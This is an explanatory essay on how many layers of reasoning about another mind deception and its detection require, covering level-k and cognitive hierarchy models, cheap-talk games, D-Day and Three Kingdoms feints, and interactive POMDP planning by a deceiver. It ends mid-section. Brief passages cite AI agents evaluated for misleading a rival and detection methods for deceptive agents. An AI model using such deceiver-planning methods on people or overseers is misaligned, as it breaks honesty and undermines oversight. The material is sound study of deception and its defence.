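# How deeply must a deceiver, and a deception detector, reason about the other's mind?

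## What is depth of reasoning about another mind, and how is it counted?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. A person can think about what somebody else thinks, or about what somebody else thinks she thinks, and so on. Depth of reasoning is the number of these layers of thought. Psychologists study it with stories and puzzles, economists with games played for money, and computer scientists with simulated agents. Deception depends on theory of mind because a deceiver has to work out what an observer will believe. An observer who wants to see through the deception has to work out what the deceiver expects the observer to believe.

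*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) introduces the subject with a house sale. The buyer at step 0 loves the house and shows it by beaming at the kitchen and asking how soon she could move in. She thinks only "I want this house", and gives no thought to the seller. The seller at step 1 takes her behaviour at face value. He thinks "She wants this house" and holds out for the full price. A buyer at step 2, the first to deceive, reasons "He will think that I want whatever I seem to want", so she yawns in the kitchen, complains about the damp and offers ten per cent less.

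The seller at step 3 is sceptical. He thinks, "She thinks that I will think that she does not want it." He therefore learns very little from her yawn and keeps his price. The buyer at step 4 expects this scepticism. She reasons, "He thinks that I think that he will believe my yawns", so he must expect keen buyers to look bored. She therefore beams as openly as the buyer at step 0, hoping that he will think she is just looking and being polite. This is a double bluff, which means deceiving someone with the truth because you expect them not to believe it. The steps can continue without limit, though few people would go much further when buying or selling a house. Buyers are at the even steps and sellers at the odd ones, and each reasons about the person one step below.

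Developmental psychologists have older terms for the same layers. *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2015) describes first-order belief, "I think that you think", as appearing at around four years of age, and second-order belief, "I think that you think that she thinks", at around eight. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) measures depth by the number of times a reasoner switches perspective. If Amy knows that Ben knows that Amy knows about a surprise party, she has switched twice, to Ben and back to herself, so her reasoning is second-order. The yawning buyer's reasoning is also second-order, because she thinks about the seller's view of her own wishes.

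### Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and the figure of 1.6

Economists measure depth of reasoning from what people do, and much of their evidence comes from a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 guesses 22. If everyone repeats this reasoning without end and expects the others to do the same, everyone guesses 0.

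A level-k model turns these stopping points into types of player. Level 0 follows a simple rule, here a random pick, and every higher level makes the best response to the level just below. In the lecture slides *Strategic Thinking*, Crawford (2024) reviews the evidence that real players stop early. In several versions of the game, first guesses cluster at the numbers that levels 1, 2 and 3 would choose. In a more demanding experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 88 people each played 16 different two-person guessing games without feedback. Of these, 43 made guesses that exactly matched a single rule in at least seven games. That rule was level 1 for 20 people, level 2 for 12, level 3 for three and the fully rational solution for eight. Hardly anybody appeared to play as level 4. Level 0 seems to exist mainly as the starting point of other players' reasoning.

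A level-2 player in this model is sure that everyone else is at level 1, which is a strange thing to be sure of. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let players expect a mixture. In their model a share f(k) of the population takes k steps of thinking, and the shares follow a Poisson distribution with a single parameter τ, which is also the average number of steps:

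$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

The Poisson form follows from an assumption about effort: each further step strains working memory more, so that the ratio of k-step thinkers to those one step below shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A player at step k does not imagine that anyone thinks as hard as she does. She knows the relative numbers of the shallower players and rescales them so that they add up to one:

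$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k, \qquad g_k(h) = 0 \quad \text{for } h \ge k$$

With τ at 1.5, about 22% of people take no steps of reasoning, 33% take one, 25% take two and 13% take three. A two-step player believes that 40% of the others pick at random and 60% guess 33. She therefore expects an average guess of 40 and guesses about 27, whereas a level-2 player in the simpler model guesses 22.

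The often-repeated claim that people reason about 1.6 levels deep comes from this model. Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of data from guessing games, and their introduction gives 1.61 as the median estimate. However, the 24 values they print have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. They range from zero, for one group of community-college students, to 3.7 for game theorists and 4.9 for a group playing for higher stakes. The median was 1.55 across 60 games of other kinds, and an earlier version of the work, *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, put it at 1.65 over 80 samples. These results support an average of one or two steps fairly well, but the estimates vary widely.

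The figure is a limited guide to deception for two reasons. First, it may be too high for signalling games, the games closest to a house sale, in which one player's choice can reveal what that player privately knows. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished estimates below 1 for these games, and suggest that working out what a signal reveals takes up memory that players would otherwise use for further steps of reasoning. Second, the average depends on the model used to estimate it. Crawford points out that a τ of 1.5 requires 22% of players to be at level 0, meaning that they do not think about the others at all, whereas the level 0 share is usually estimated at zero when the model leaves it free to vary.

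### Why one agent carries several numbers

A level number means little unless we know how level 0 is defined, and that definition changes with the setting. According to Crawford's lecture course *Behavioural Economics* (2014), level-0 players are usually assumed to choose at random in most games, to be drawn to whatever stands out when labels matter, and to tell the truth when players can talk.

Levels are harder to count in conversation, because it has two roles and a theorist can define level 0 separately for each. Crawford's 2024 slides define levels this way in a game between a stock analyst and a client. The analyst knows how good a share is, reports a number, and profits if the client overvalues the share. An honest analyst and a client who believes the report are both level 0. An analyst who exaggerates and a client who corrects for the exaggeration are both level 1. An analyst who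 exaggerates twice as much, to stay ahead of that client's correction, is level 2.

In the same slides, Crawford tells a story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Cao Cao is fleeing and has to choose between two roads. His enemy Kongming waits on one and lights campfires there in plain view. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and runs into the ambush. Crawford puts Cao Cao, the sceptic, at level 2 and Kongming, the double-bluffer, at level 3. The sceptical client in the analyst game does the same kind of thinking as Cao Cao but is counted at level 1.

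Computer scientists count differently again. Many of them use the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), a planning model in which an agent holds beliefs about hidden facts and about other agents' beliefs and plans. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi set it out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011). In the original numbering, which *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) restates, a level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), Alon, Barnby and colleagues use the term depth of mentalizing (DoM) and start at -1. A DoM(-1) agent has no model of other agents, and at each higher level, a DoM(k) agent models the others as DoM(k-1). Their DoM(0) is thus the seller who takes the buyer at face value, and he already reasons about her, inferring what she wants from what she does. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), an evaluation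 of AI systems that handle both pictures and text, labels an agent ToM-0 if it simply acts on its preferences and ToM-1 if it misleads a rival about where a reward is. The number may be so low because the deceiver has to think about only one mental state, the rival's belief about a box.

The step on the house-sale ladder gives all of these a common measure. It always equals DoM plus one.

| Step | In the house sale | DoM | Original I-POMDP level | Level in the *Three Kingdoms* story | Level in the analyst game | Label in *Belief Without Behavior* |
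|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buyer who shows her delight | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ToM-0 |
| 1 | Seller who takes her at face value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | Buyer who feigns boredom | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | ToM-1 |
| 3 | Seller who expects feigning | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 4 | Buyer who shows delight and expects disbelief | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | none |

Comparing the raw numbers across roles suggests false differences and hides real ones. In the analyst game, the liar and the client who corrects for the lie are both at level 1, so lying and detecting lies look equally deep. The *Three Kingdoms* numbering puts the sceptic a level above the liar. Each role involves the same reasoning in both cases, and the common count always puts the sceptic one step above the liar. Labels containing a zero can be misleading in a similar way. ToM-0 in *Belief Without Behavior* is an agent that cannot deceive, while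 DoM(0) is an observer whom others can deceive, and they are a full step apart.

The figure of 1.6 is hard to apply to other studies for the same reason. Alon and colleagues quote it in their 2023 study, which numbers its levels from minus one. If 1.6 is a level on that scale, the average person falls between the buyer who feigns boredom and the seller who expects it. If it is a count of steps up from the lowest level, she falls between the seller who believes everything and the buyer who feigns boredom. Neither reading is well supported, because Camerer and colleagues measured the figure in games where every player has the same role and nobody sends a message.

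Step 1 of the count describes the reasoning that would justify believing a message. A person may instead believe it out of habit, without thinking about the sender, and behaviour alone rarely shows whether the reasoning took place.

### Depth reached, depth used and depth attributed

A single level number conflates three quantities: how deeply a person can reason about another mind, how deeply she does so on a given occasion, and how deeply she thinks the other side is reasoning.

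The deepest level people can reach is hard to determine because it varies with the task. Valle and colleagues gave 110 Italians, aged from 14 to their early twenties, a story and asked them to predict what a character would do. The average score was 0.87 out of 1.5 on second-order questions and 0.40 on third-order ones. Even the young adults did worse on the third order, scoring 0.74 against 1.00 on the second. But when the same people only had to choose between two descriptions of what a character thought, they were right about 85% of the time at the third, fourth and fifth levels, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Predicting behaviour from a deeply nested belief therefore seems harder than recognising the belief, and a deceiver needs to be able to make such predictions.

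A person may have good reason to stop well short of this limit, so a low level of reasoning in an experiment is weak evidence that her limit is low. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu, 2024) shows that players with no limit on their reasoning can make the choices the cognitive hierarchy model predicts, provided they share certain beliefs about how far everyone else reasons. A player who expects shallow opponents gains nothing from thinking further. The two-person guessing game is an extreme case. The lower number always wins, so anyone who takes even one step of reasoning picks zero, however much further she could have gone.

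Attributed depth is a guess about how deeply the other side reasons, and it can be too high or too low. The level-k model, as Lin (2022) describes it in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, fixes this guess by assuming that each player thinks she is exactly one level deeper than the rest. In Lin's own model, players start with a range of possible levels for the others and rule some out as they watch them move. Top and colleagues dropped an assumption similar to the level-k one from their earlier logic, because an adult who can reason at the second order may still think that a small child or an animal has no theory of mind at all. In simulations reported in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents mistook a guileless partner for a trickster and did worse as a result. This is over-mentalizing,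 or reading more strategy into behaviour than produced it, as a seller at step 3 does when the yawning buyer really is bored.

### Lying, deceiving, and three ways to cope with a deceiver

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying from deception by what each requires of the speaker. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Lying requires words with accepted meanings but no theory of mind, because the statement is a lie however the listener interprets it. Deception requires a model of the listener, because a message is deceptive if the speaker expects it to leave the listener with beliefs further from the truth than some other message would have.

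Sobel makes "further from the truth" exact. Let μ(·|m) be the listener's beliefs after message m. Then m is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another message n, one that leaves the truth some probability, such that

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho$$

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all. The deceptive message waters down the better beliefs with false ones. Suppose that a keen buyer's smile would leave the seller 90% sure that she is keen, and that her yawn leaves him 30% sure. The yawn is deceptive with p equal to one third: his beliefs after it are one part what the smile would have taught him and two parts certainty that she does not care. She has told no lie, because a yawn has no accepted meaning.

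Lies without deception are common too. If every seller calls his house charming and every buyer discounts the word, the false claims mislead nobody. The double-bluffing buyer, by contrast, deceives while saying only true things. A listener who ignores a message altogether cannot be deceived by it, because no other message would have brought his beliefs closer to the facts.

Sobel's definition of deception includes a doctor who hides a painful diagnosis for the patient's sake. The kind at issue in the house sale is acting or speaking so as to give someone else a false belief from which one expects to gain. Sobel's nearest term is "bluff", but under his formal test, a speaker bluffs only if they would have behaved differently towards someone who already knew the truth. Cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody, can never pass that test because it has no effect on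 a listener who knows the truth. A plain lie told for profit would therefore not count as a bluff, so the broader definition based on expected gain is more useful here.

An observer who faces a deceiver can succeed in three ways. Noticing means flagging that the other's behaviour does not fit any expected type, without knowing what the deceiver is up to. In the house sale, the seller notices if he remarks that this buyer has come back four times to a house she calls dull. Seeing through means recovering the hidden truth or intention by modelling the deceiver's plan. The seller does this if he works out that the buyer is feigning, and why, and so arrives at what the house is worth to her. Resisting means choosing actions that limit the observer's loss, whether or not the observer has noticed anything, as when the seller sets a price and refuses to discuss it. None of the three guarantees another.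 A seller who must have the money by Friday may see through the buyer's pretence and still give way, and a fixed price protects even a seller who suspects nothing.

They also require different depths of theory of mind from the seller, so which side needs more depth may differ for each. To see through a step 2 buyer, he has to represent her plan, including its model of him, which puts him at step 3. Noticing seems to require less. A step 1 seller already has a picture of how keen and indifferent buyers behave, and can notice that this one matches neither. Alon and colleagues' 2024 proposal relies on this possibility. Their shallower agent cannot correctly infer what a deeper one intends, but it can detect the mismatch, stop relying on its beliefs about the opponent and play defensively. Resisting may take no model of the buyer at all, since a fixed price works the same way on every visitor.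 However, a seller who will not bargain also turns away the buyer who was telling the truth about the damp.

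## How many steps does a lie need, and how many does seeing through it need?

In the house sale, the buyer needs two steps of reasoning to feign boredom, and the seller needs three to see through it. The observer's disadvantage need not last, because the buyer can respond by reasoning a step further, and so can the seller. Economists have worked out where this leads in games of cheap talk. In these games, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a free message about it. The receiver hears the message and acts.

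### Why fully rational players cannot fool each other

Economists usually start from a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. It assumes that everyone correctly predicts how the others behave, including how often they lie. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) explains why cheap talk between enemies doesn't affect how they play in equilibrium. If the sender's message carried information, the receiver would use it to do better. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the sender would then do worse and would switch to a message that revealed nothing. So in every equilibrium the message is uninformative and the receiver ignores it.

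When the sender's and receiver's interests conflict only in part, the sender can convey some information, but she deliberately keeps it vague. Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that she divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more she can convey. The receiver may guess wrong in a particular case, but he is right on average.

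Whether anyone is fooled here depends on the definition of deception. Suppose half of all houses are damp. Sellers of dry houses always say "dry", and so do half of the sellers of damp houses. A buyer who hears "dry" should put the chance of damp at one third, and over many houses that estimate will be right on average. But a seller who lies about a damp house leaves her at one third when the truth would have made her certain of the damp. Sobel gives an example of this form and counts it as deception in equilibrium, because the seller could have brought her closer to the truth. Between outright enemies even this kind of deception disappears, because the receiver ignores every message.

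Real deception differs from the equilibrium prediction. *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) begins with Henry Blodget, a stock analyst at Merrill Lynch. The bank rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and between 1999 and 2001 Blodget gave no internet share a 4 or a 5. He kept a favourable rating on the marketing firm LifeMinders while its price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and criticised the share in private emails to colleagues. Regulators later banned him from the industry for life. In equilibrium, investors would have allowed for his bias, and his ratings would have misled nobody.

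Crawford lists patterns in behavior that equilibrium theory doesn't explain. Deception is systematic, and liars tend to lie in the direction that would benefit them if they were believed. Senders are also more truthful, and receivers more trusting, than they would be in any equilibrium, as Wang and colleagues found in the laboratory.

### One lie, worked through

The level-k account drops the assumption that everyone predicts everyone else correctly. It starts with an honest sender and a receiver who believes the sender, and then each side in turn chooses its best response to the other's previous strategy.

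Wang and colleagues built a simple version of the analyst's problem. The analyst learns a number S, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and tells the client a number M from the same range. The client then picks an action A, also from 1 to 5. Their payoffs in points are

$$u_{\text{client}} = 110 - 20\,|S-A|^{1.4}, \qquad u_{\text{analyst}} = 110 - 20\,|S+b-A|^{1.4}$$

The client does best when his action equals S, and the analyst does best when it equals S + b, where the bias b measures how far her interests differ from his. Both know b, but only she knows S. In what follows b is 1, so she wants an action one higher than he does. Each loses 20 points if the action is one away from their own ideal, and about 53 if it is two away.

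An honest analyst, at step 0, reports M = S. A client at step 1 believes her and picks A = M. The analyst at step 2 expects this and adds one to the truth. The client at step 3 expects that and subtracts one from what he hears. At step 4 she adds two, and at step 5 he subtracts two. Each cell in the table gives the client's action, the analyst's payoff and the client's payoff, in that order, when S is 2.

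| Analyst | Client believes (step 1) | Client subtracts one (step 3) | Client subtracts two (step 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, says 2 (step 0) | picks 2: 90, 110 | picks 1: 57, 90 | picks 1: 57, 90 |
| Liar, says 3 (step 2) | picks 3: 110, 90 | picks 2: 90, 110 | picks 1: 57, 90 |
| Double exaggerator, says 4 (step 4) | picks 4: 90, 57 | picks 3: 110, 90 | picks 2: 90, 110 |

If the client believes the lie, the liar gets 110 and he gets 90. If he is a sceptic who reasons one step beyond her, the same lie gets her 90 and he gets 110. She can get 110 again by exaggerating by two, because the sceptic takes off only one. But if she tells the simple lie to a client who takes off two, he picks 1, which is one below the truth. She then gets about 57, and he gets 90, the same as the gullible client.

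The pattern follows from a little algebra. Let the analyst exaggerate by i units of bias and the client discount by j. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the client's action is

$$A = S + (i-j)\,b$$

He therefore misses his ideal by |i − j| units of bias and scores 110 only if i = j. She misses hers by |i − j − 1| units and scores 110 only if i = j + 1. On the common count, her step is 2i and his is 2j + 1, so each scores 110 only when exactly one step above the other.

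The first lie thus needs step 2, and seeing through it needs step 3. After that, neither role needs more depth than the other, and reasoning more deeply than the opponent doesn't guarantee success. In the table, a player who is three steps ahead still earns more than the opponent, 90 to 57, but less than the 110 she would have earned by reasoning less deeply. The double exaggerator gets no more from a believer than she would have by telling him the truth.

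Knowing how a deceiver lies reveals the truth only if she sends different messages for different facts. A step 2 analyst says 5 whether she sees a 4 or a 5, because the scale stops at 5. A client one step above her knows this, but when he hears 5 he cannot tell which number she saw. Wang and colleagues have him pick 4. If the truth was 5, he loses 20 points even though he modelled her perfectly.

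### D-Day and the choice of target

Before the Allies invaded France in June 1944, they placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans concentrated their defence at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) turns a simplified version of this story into a game. The fake army is a message about where the Allies intend to attack, and sending it takes them very few resources. The Allies' payoff is listed first and the Germans' second, and a is greater than 1 because an undefended Calais was worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy.

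| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a, −a | 0, 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

In the standard equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability, and the Allies expect a payoff of a/(1 + a). If a is 1.4, the probability is 42% and the expected payoff is 0.58. The fake army has no effect. This equilibrium doesn't explain why the Germans would pay attention to an easily faked message from an enemy, or why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't feint at Normandy and take Calais.

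Crawford draws senders and receivers each from a mixed population. Most are "mortals", who reason to a fixed step and stop. Because there are only two places to attack, behaviour in each role alternates as the number of steps rises. Senders at step 2 lie, those at step 4 tell the truth and those at step 6 lie again. Receivers at step 1 believe the message, those at step 3 invert it and those at step 5 believe it again. Every mortal sender expects to succeed, so all of them attack Calais, the better target. The liars announce Normandy, expecting the Germans to believe them, and the truth-tellers announce Calais, expecting the Germans to invert the message.

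The remaining players, called "sophisticated", know how common each kind of mortal is and correctly predict what other sophisticated players will do. If few Allies are sophisticated, sophisticated Germans should defend Calais whatever message they receive, because nearly every attacker is a mortal heading there. Sophisticated Allies know that no message will change what these Germans do. Their best message is therefore the one that fools the more common kind of mortal German, and they must then choose a target.

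Suppose half of the Germans are believers, a sixth are inverters and a third are sophisticated, and a is 1.4. If the Allies announce Normandy and attack Calais, only the believers leave Calais undefended, so the Allies' expected payoff is 1.4 × 0.5, or 0.70. If they announce Calais and attack Normandy, both the believers and the sophisticated Germans leave Normandy undefended. Winning there is worth only 1, but the Allies win five times out of six, so their expected payoff is 0.83. They therefore feint at Calais and land in Normandy, as the Allies did in 1944.

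The result depends on the mix of opponents. Crawford works out the limits for a population with three believers to every inverter and three liars to every truth-teller. The historical pattern then requires believers to be fewer than 58% of the Germans and sophisticated players fewer than 26% of the Allies. With more believers than that, feinting at Normandy and attacking Calais becomes the better plan. A later survey, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), rules out this reverse plan in any equilibrium without randomising. That claim is too strong, because Crawford's 2001 analysis includes such equilibria. For example, if 70% of the Germans are believers, 20% inverters and 10% sophisticated, attacking Calais earns 0.98 and attacking Normandy 0.80. Since the model can produce either landing, how well it explains the history depends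 on how well the share of believers can be measured, and nobody measured it in 1944.

In this equilibrium, the sophisticated Germans knowingly leave Normandy open to the sophisticated Allies. Suppose that 60% of the Allies are liars, 20% truth-tellers and 20% sophisticated. An announcement of Calais may come from a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or from a sophisticated player, who will attack Normandy. Averaged over all the Allies they might face, the Germans lose 0.20 if they defend Calais and 0.28 if they defend Normandy, so they defend Calais. Reasoning more deeply would not help them, because they already understand both plans and only lack knowledge of which enemy they face. In the terms used for the house seller, they are resisting without being able to see through this particular opponent.

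When sophisticated players are common on both sides, the other kind of equilibrium appears. The sophisticated players randomise in a way that cancels out anything anyone could gain by fooling the mortals. Every type in a given role therefore expects the same payoff as in the game without messages, which for the Allies is again 0.58. The published version of *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) states in its abstract that the rational players' strategies protect all players from exploitation, including those who would believe anything.

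Sophisticated players have an advantage only while they are fairly rare. When the equilibrium involves no randomising, they earn more than mortals, so their numbers should grow over time. Once they are common enough for the randomising equilibrium, the advantage disappears and the two kinds can coexist. In the equilibria without randomising, a player who knows how common each kind of opponent is can find the sophisticated strategy with at most three rounds of ruling out bad options. This knowledge replaces much of the further reasoning the player would otherwise need.

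A feint's success can also be explained with both sides fully rational. In a model by Hendricks and McAfee, which Crawford reviews, the attacker divides real forces between two places and the defender sees only a noisy signal of where they are. Some misdirection succeeds in equilibrium. Crawford objects that faking an army took few Allied resources, so the feint was closer to cheap talk than to a large diversion of troops. The model also treats the two places as identical, so it can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and not at Normandy. These objections are good ones for D-Day, but they are weaker where a convincing feint would tie up a large part of the deceiver's forces.

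### How a true message deceives

The ambush in *Three Kingdoms* has the same structure, except that the message is true. Cao Cao could take the easy Main Road or the rough Huarong Road, where Kongming waited by his campfires. In the novel, Cao Cao cites military texts that advise a general to show force where he is weak. Kongming cites the tactic of "letting weak points look weak and strong points look strong".

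Kongming, at step 4, wins by reasoning one step further than Cao Cao, at step 3, just as the Allies won at step 2 if the Germans were at step 1. Kongming tells the truth and the Allies lie, but both know how their opponent will respond to the message. Like the Allies, Kongming wins at the less valuable location, since both generals would have preferred the Main Road.

Cao Cao would also have ridden into the ambush if Kongming had been at step 0 and had lit fires where he was camping just to keep warm. With only two options, a player who is one step ahead wins, but one who is three steps ahead loses. A sender at step 4 tells the truth to a receiver at step 1, who believes it and defends the right place. A receiver at step 5 believes the lie of a sender at step 2. Crawford and colleagues suggest that this may have happened on D-Day. The Germans may simply have believed in the fake army, or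 they may have inverted the message "one too many times" and ended up believing it. In the second case, they would have been deceived despite reasoning three steps further than the Allies.

The same survey gives a more recent case of inversion. Four days before the 2004 US presidential election, Osama bin Laden released a video that attacked George W. Bush and dismissed his opponent, John Kerry. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, CIA analysts concluded that bin Laden wanted to help Bush win. Voters who took the attack at face value and wanted the opposite of what bin Laden wanted would vote for Bush. If the analysts were right, bin Laden was at step 2 and they were at step 3. But the video is also consistent with bin Laden meaning what he said, in which case the analysts had over-mentalized.

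### What if reasoning does not start from honesty?

All of these counts start with a sender who tells the truth, rather than with the random choices usual in games without messages. Crawford defends this change by arguing that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first try to understand its literal meaning and only then consider why the speaker might have sent it. He calls the evidence for this limited.

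The assumption cannot simply be dropped. If level-0 senders chose their messages at random, a receiver at the next step would have no reason to listen, and the sender above him would gain nothing by lying to someone who ignores the message. The same would hold at every higher step, so nobody would deceive anybody, however deeply the players reasoned.

Other changes to level 0 matter less. In Ellingsen and Östling's model, as Crawford and colleagues describe it, level-0 receivers act at random instead of believing what they hear, and players prefer honesty when lying would gain them nothing. A level-1 sender therefore tells the truth, because no message can influence a receiver who acts at random. In Crawford's version, a level-1 sender already lies. Much of this difference is in how the levels are numbered, because a receiver one level above the honest sender still believes the message, and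 a sender one level above that receiver still lies.

How many steps it takes to see through a lie depends on how familiar the lie is. Writers of reference letters, for example, overstate their candidates' merits, and readers know it. If a similar habit is level 0 in the analyst game, the naive analyst adds one to the truth without thinking about the client. A client at step 1, who knows only what analysts usually do, will then subtract one. When level 0 is honesty, the client needs three steps to make the same subtraction.

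Researchers can learn more about level 0 from how people explain their choices. Penczynski collected written messages from 47 people playing hide-and-seek games, and both their choices and their messages supported a level-k model. But hiders and seekers both seemed to begin by thinking about what a seeker would do first, so level 0 was not the same for the two roles. Crawford and Iriberri, who fitted a similar model to choices alone, had assumed that the same principles determine level 0 for both roles. The same choices can therefore support more than one account of where the reasoning began.

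Another weak point is that level-k players are certain of each other's depth, so an extra step can turn a winning message into a losing one. A sender in the cognitive hierarchy model allows for a mixture of receivers. On D-Day, if she thought that seven in ten would believe her and three in ten would assume the opposite of what she said, she would lie, and a few deeper receivers would rarely change her mind. Crawford and colleagues note that being too clever can hurt a player as much as being too simple in a level-k model, but not in a cognitive hierarchy. They find the level-k version more realistic. So the rule that the winner reasons exactly one step deeper holds for a player who is sure of the other's depth, while a player who is unsure does better to prepare for the most likely mix.

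The other side's depth is difficult to infer because players at different steps can behave the same way. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) states that an observer can infer depth from an action only if each level, up to the depth of interest, leads to a different action. The paper criticises a bargaining game that researchers had used to measure strategic depth, because in a simple version of it a level-2 player makes the same proposal as a level-0 player. The two-place games have the same defect, since a true message may come from step 0 or step 4. The analyst's game separates the steps better when S is low. When S is 2, analysts at steps 0, 2, 4 and 6 say 2, 3, 4 and 5. When S is 4, only the honest analyst says 4 and all the others say 5. Even when each step gives a different message, only someone who knows S can infer the analyst's depth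 from it. A client who hears 4 cannot tell whether S is 4 and the analyst is honest, or S is 2 and the analyst is at step 4.

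## How does a planner exploit an observer who learns from its actions?

Unlike a lie in a game of cheap talk, an action usually requires the deceiver to give something up, and observers learn from it even when nobody speaks. A shopper who walks the length of a market for oranges shows every stallholder roughly what she would pay for one. If she knows they are watching, she can choose her route to influence what they conclude. The interactive POMDP can be used to calculate what she should do and how a suspicious stallholder should respond.

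### Putting another mind into the plan

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a single agent who has to plan without seeing everything that matters. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* illustrates it with a game in which one door hides a prize worth 10 points and another hides a tiger. A player who opens the tiger's door loses 100 points. She can give up 1 point to listen, and she hears the growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. She estimates the probability that the tiger is behind each door, updates it after each growl and chooses the action with the best expected result. On her last move, she should open a door only if she is more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one.

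Now suppose that a second player may also open doors, and that the tiger's position is drawn afresh whenever anyone does. An ordinary POMDP can only treat the second player as noise. Old growls become less reliable, and the first player never learns anything about the second one's habits. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead add the other player to the list of things the agent is uncertain about. An agent i who faces an agent j then has beliefs about interactive states:

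$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

Here S is the set of possible states of the world and M_j the set of possible models of j. A model can be a simple rule, such as "j acts at random". It can also be a type, which consists of j's beliefs and everything else that determines j's choices, such as what j can do, what j can observe and what j wants. Beliefs become nested because j's beliefs may include models of i.

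The framework assumes that agents cannot see each other's minds or change them directly. A deceiver can therefore change an observer's beliefs only by doing something the observer can detect.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, write the belief updates compactly for two agents who are uncertain only about each other. With slightly simpler symbols, an observer at DoM(0) uses

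$$p(\psi \mid h_t) \;\propto\; P_{-1}(a_t \mid \psi, h_{t-1})\; p(\psi \mid h_{t-1})$$

where ψ stands for what the other agent wants, a_t for her latest action and h_t for everything that has happened so far. In words, the observer asks how likely each kind of agent would have been to act as she did, and shifts his belief towards the likelier kinds. The subscript −1 marks the weak point. He calculates these likelihoods for agents who give no thought to being watched.

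The DoM(1) deceiver has to keep track of two things, what the observer wants (φ) and what he currently believes about her (b):

$$p(\varphi, b' \mid h_t) \;\propto\; \sum_{b} P_0(o_t \mid \varphi, b)\; P(b' \mid b, a_t)\; p(\varphi, b \mid h_{t-1})$$

The first factor checks her guesses about him against his latest move, o_t. The second works out his new belief b′ by putting her own action into his updating formula, and the third is what she thought before. She then values each action by

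$$Q(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(a_t, o_t) + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} Q(a_{t+1})\right]$$

which is her reward now plus the best she can expect afterwards, discounted by γ and averaged over the responses that her model of the observer predicts. Her action affects this sum directly, through the reward u, and also indirectly, through what the observer will do next. Alon, Barnby and colleagues break the indirect effect into a chain:

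$$\frac{\partial P(o_{t+1})}{\partial \pi_D} = \frac{\partial P(o_{t+1})}{\partial \pi_O}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi_O}{\partial b_O}\cdot\frac{\partial b_O}{\partial \pi_D}$$

A change in the deceiver's behaviour π_D changes the observer's belief b_O, which changes his plan π_O and therefore what he does. Deception is worthwhile when the deceiver gains more through this chain than she immediately loses by taking the action. The observer can block the chain by learning nothing from her behaviour, or by acting the same way whatever he believes, as a seller with a fixed price does.

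### Buying fruit in front of the seller

Alon and colleagues applied this machinery in 2023 to a small game between a buyer and a seller. An apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer walks to one of them and eats it, which earns her its value to her, r, minus the distance she walked, d. The seller sees where she went and how far each fruit was, but doesn't know her tastes. He then sets a price m for each fruit, and she has to buy one of them. If i₁ is the fruit she picks first and i₃ the one she buys, then

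$$U_{\text{buyer}} = r(i_1) - d(i_1) + r(i_3) - m(i_3), \qquad U_{\text{seller}} = m(i_3)$$

The two values add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices. The seller initially treats every possible taste as equally likely. In the simulations, buyers choose with some randomness. Without it, the calculations are simple enough to do by hand.

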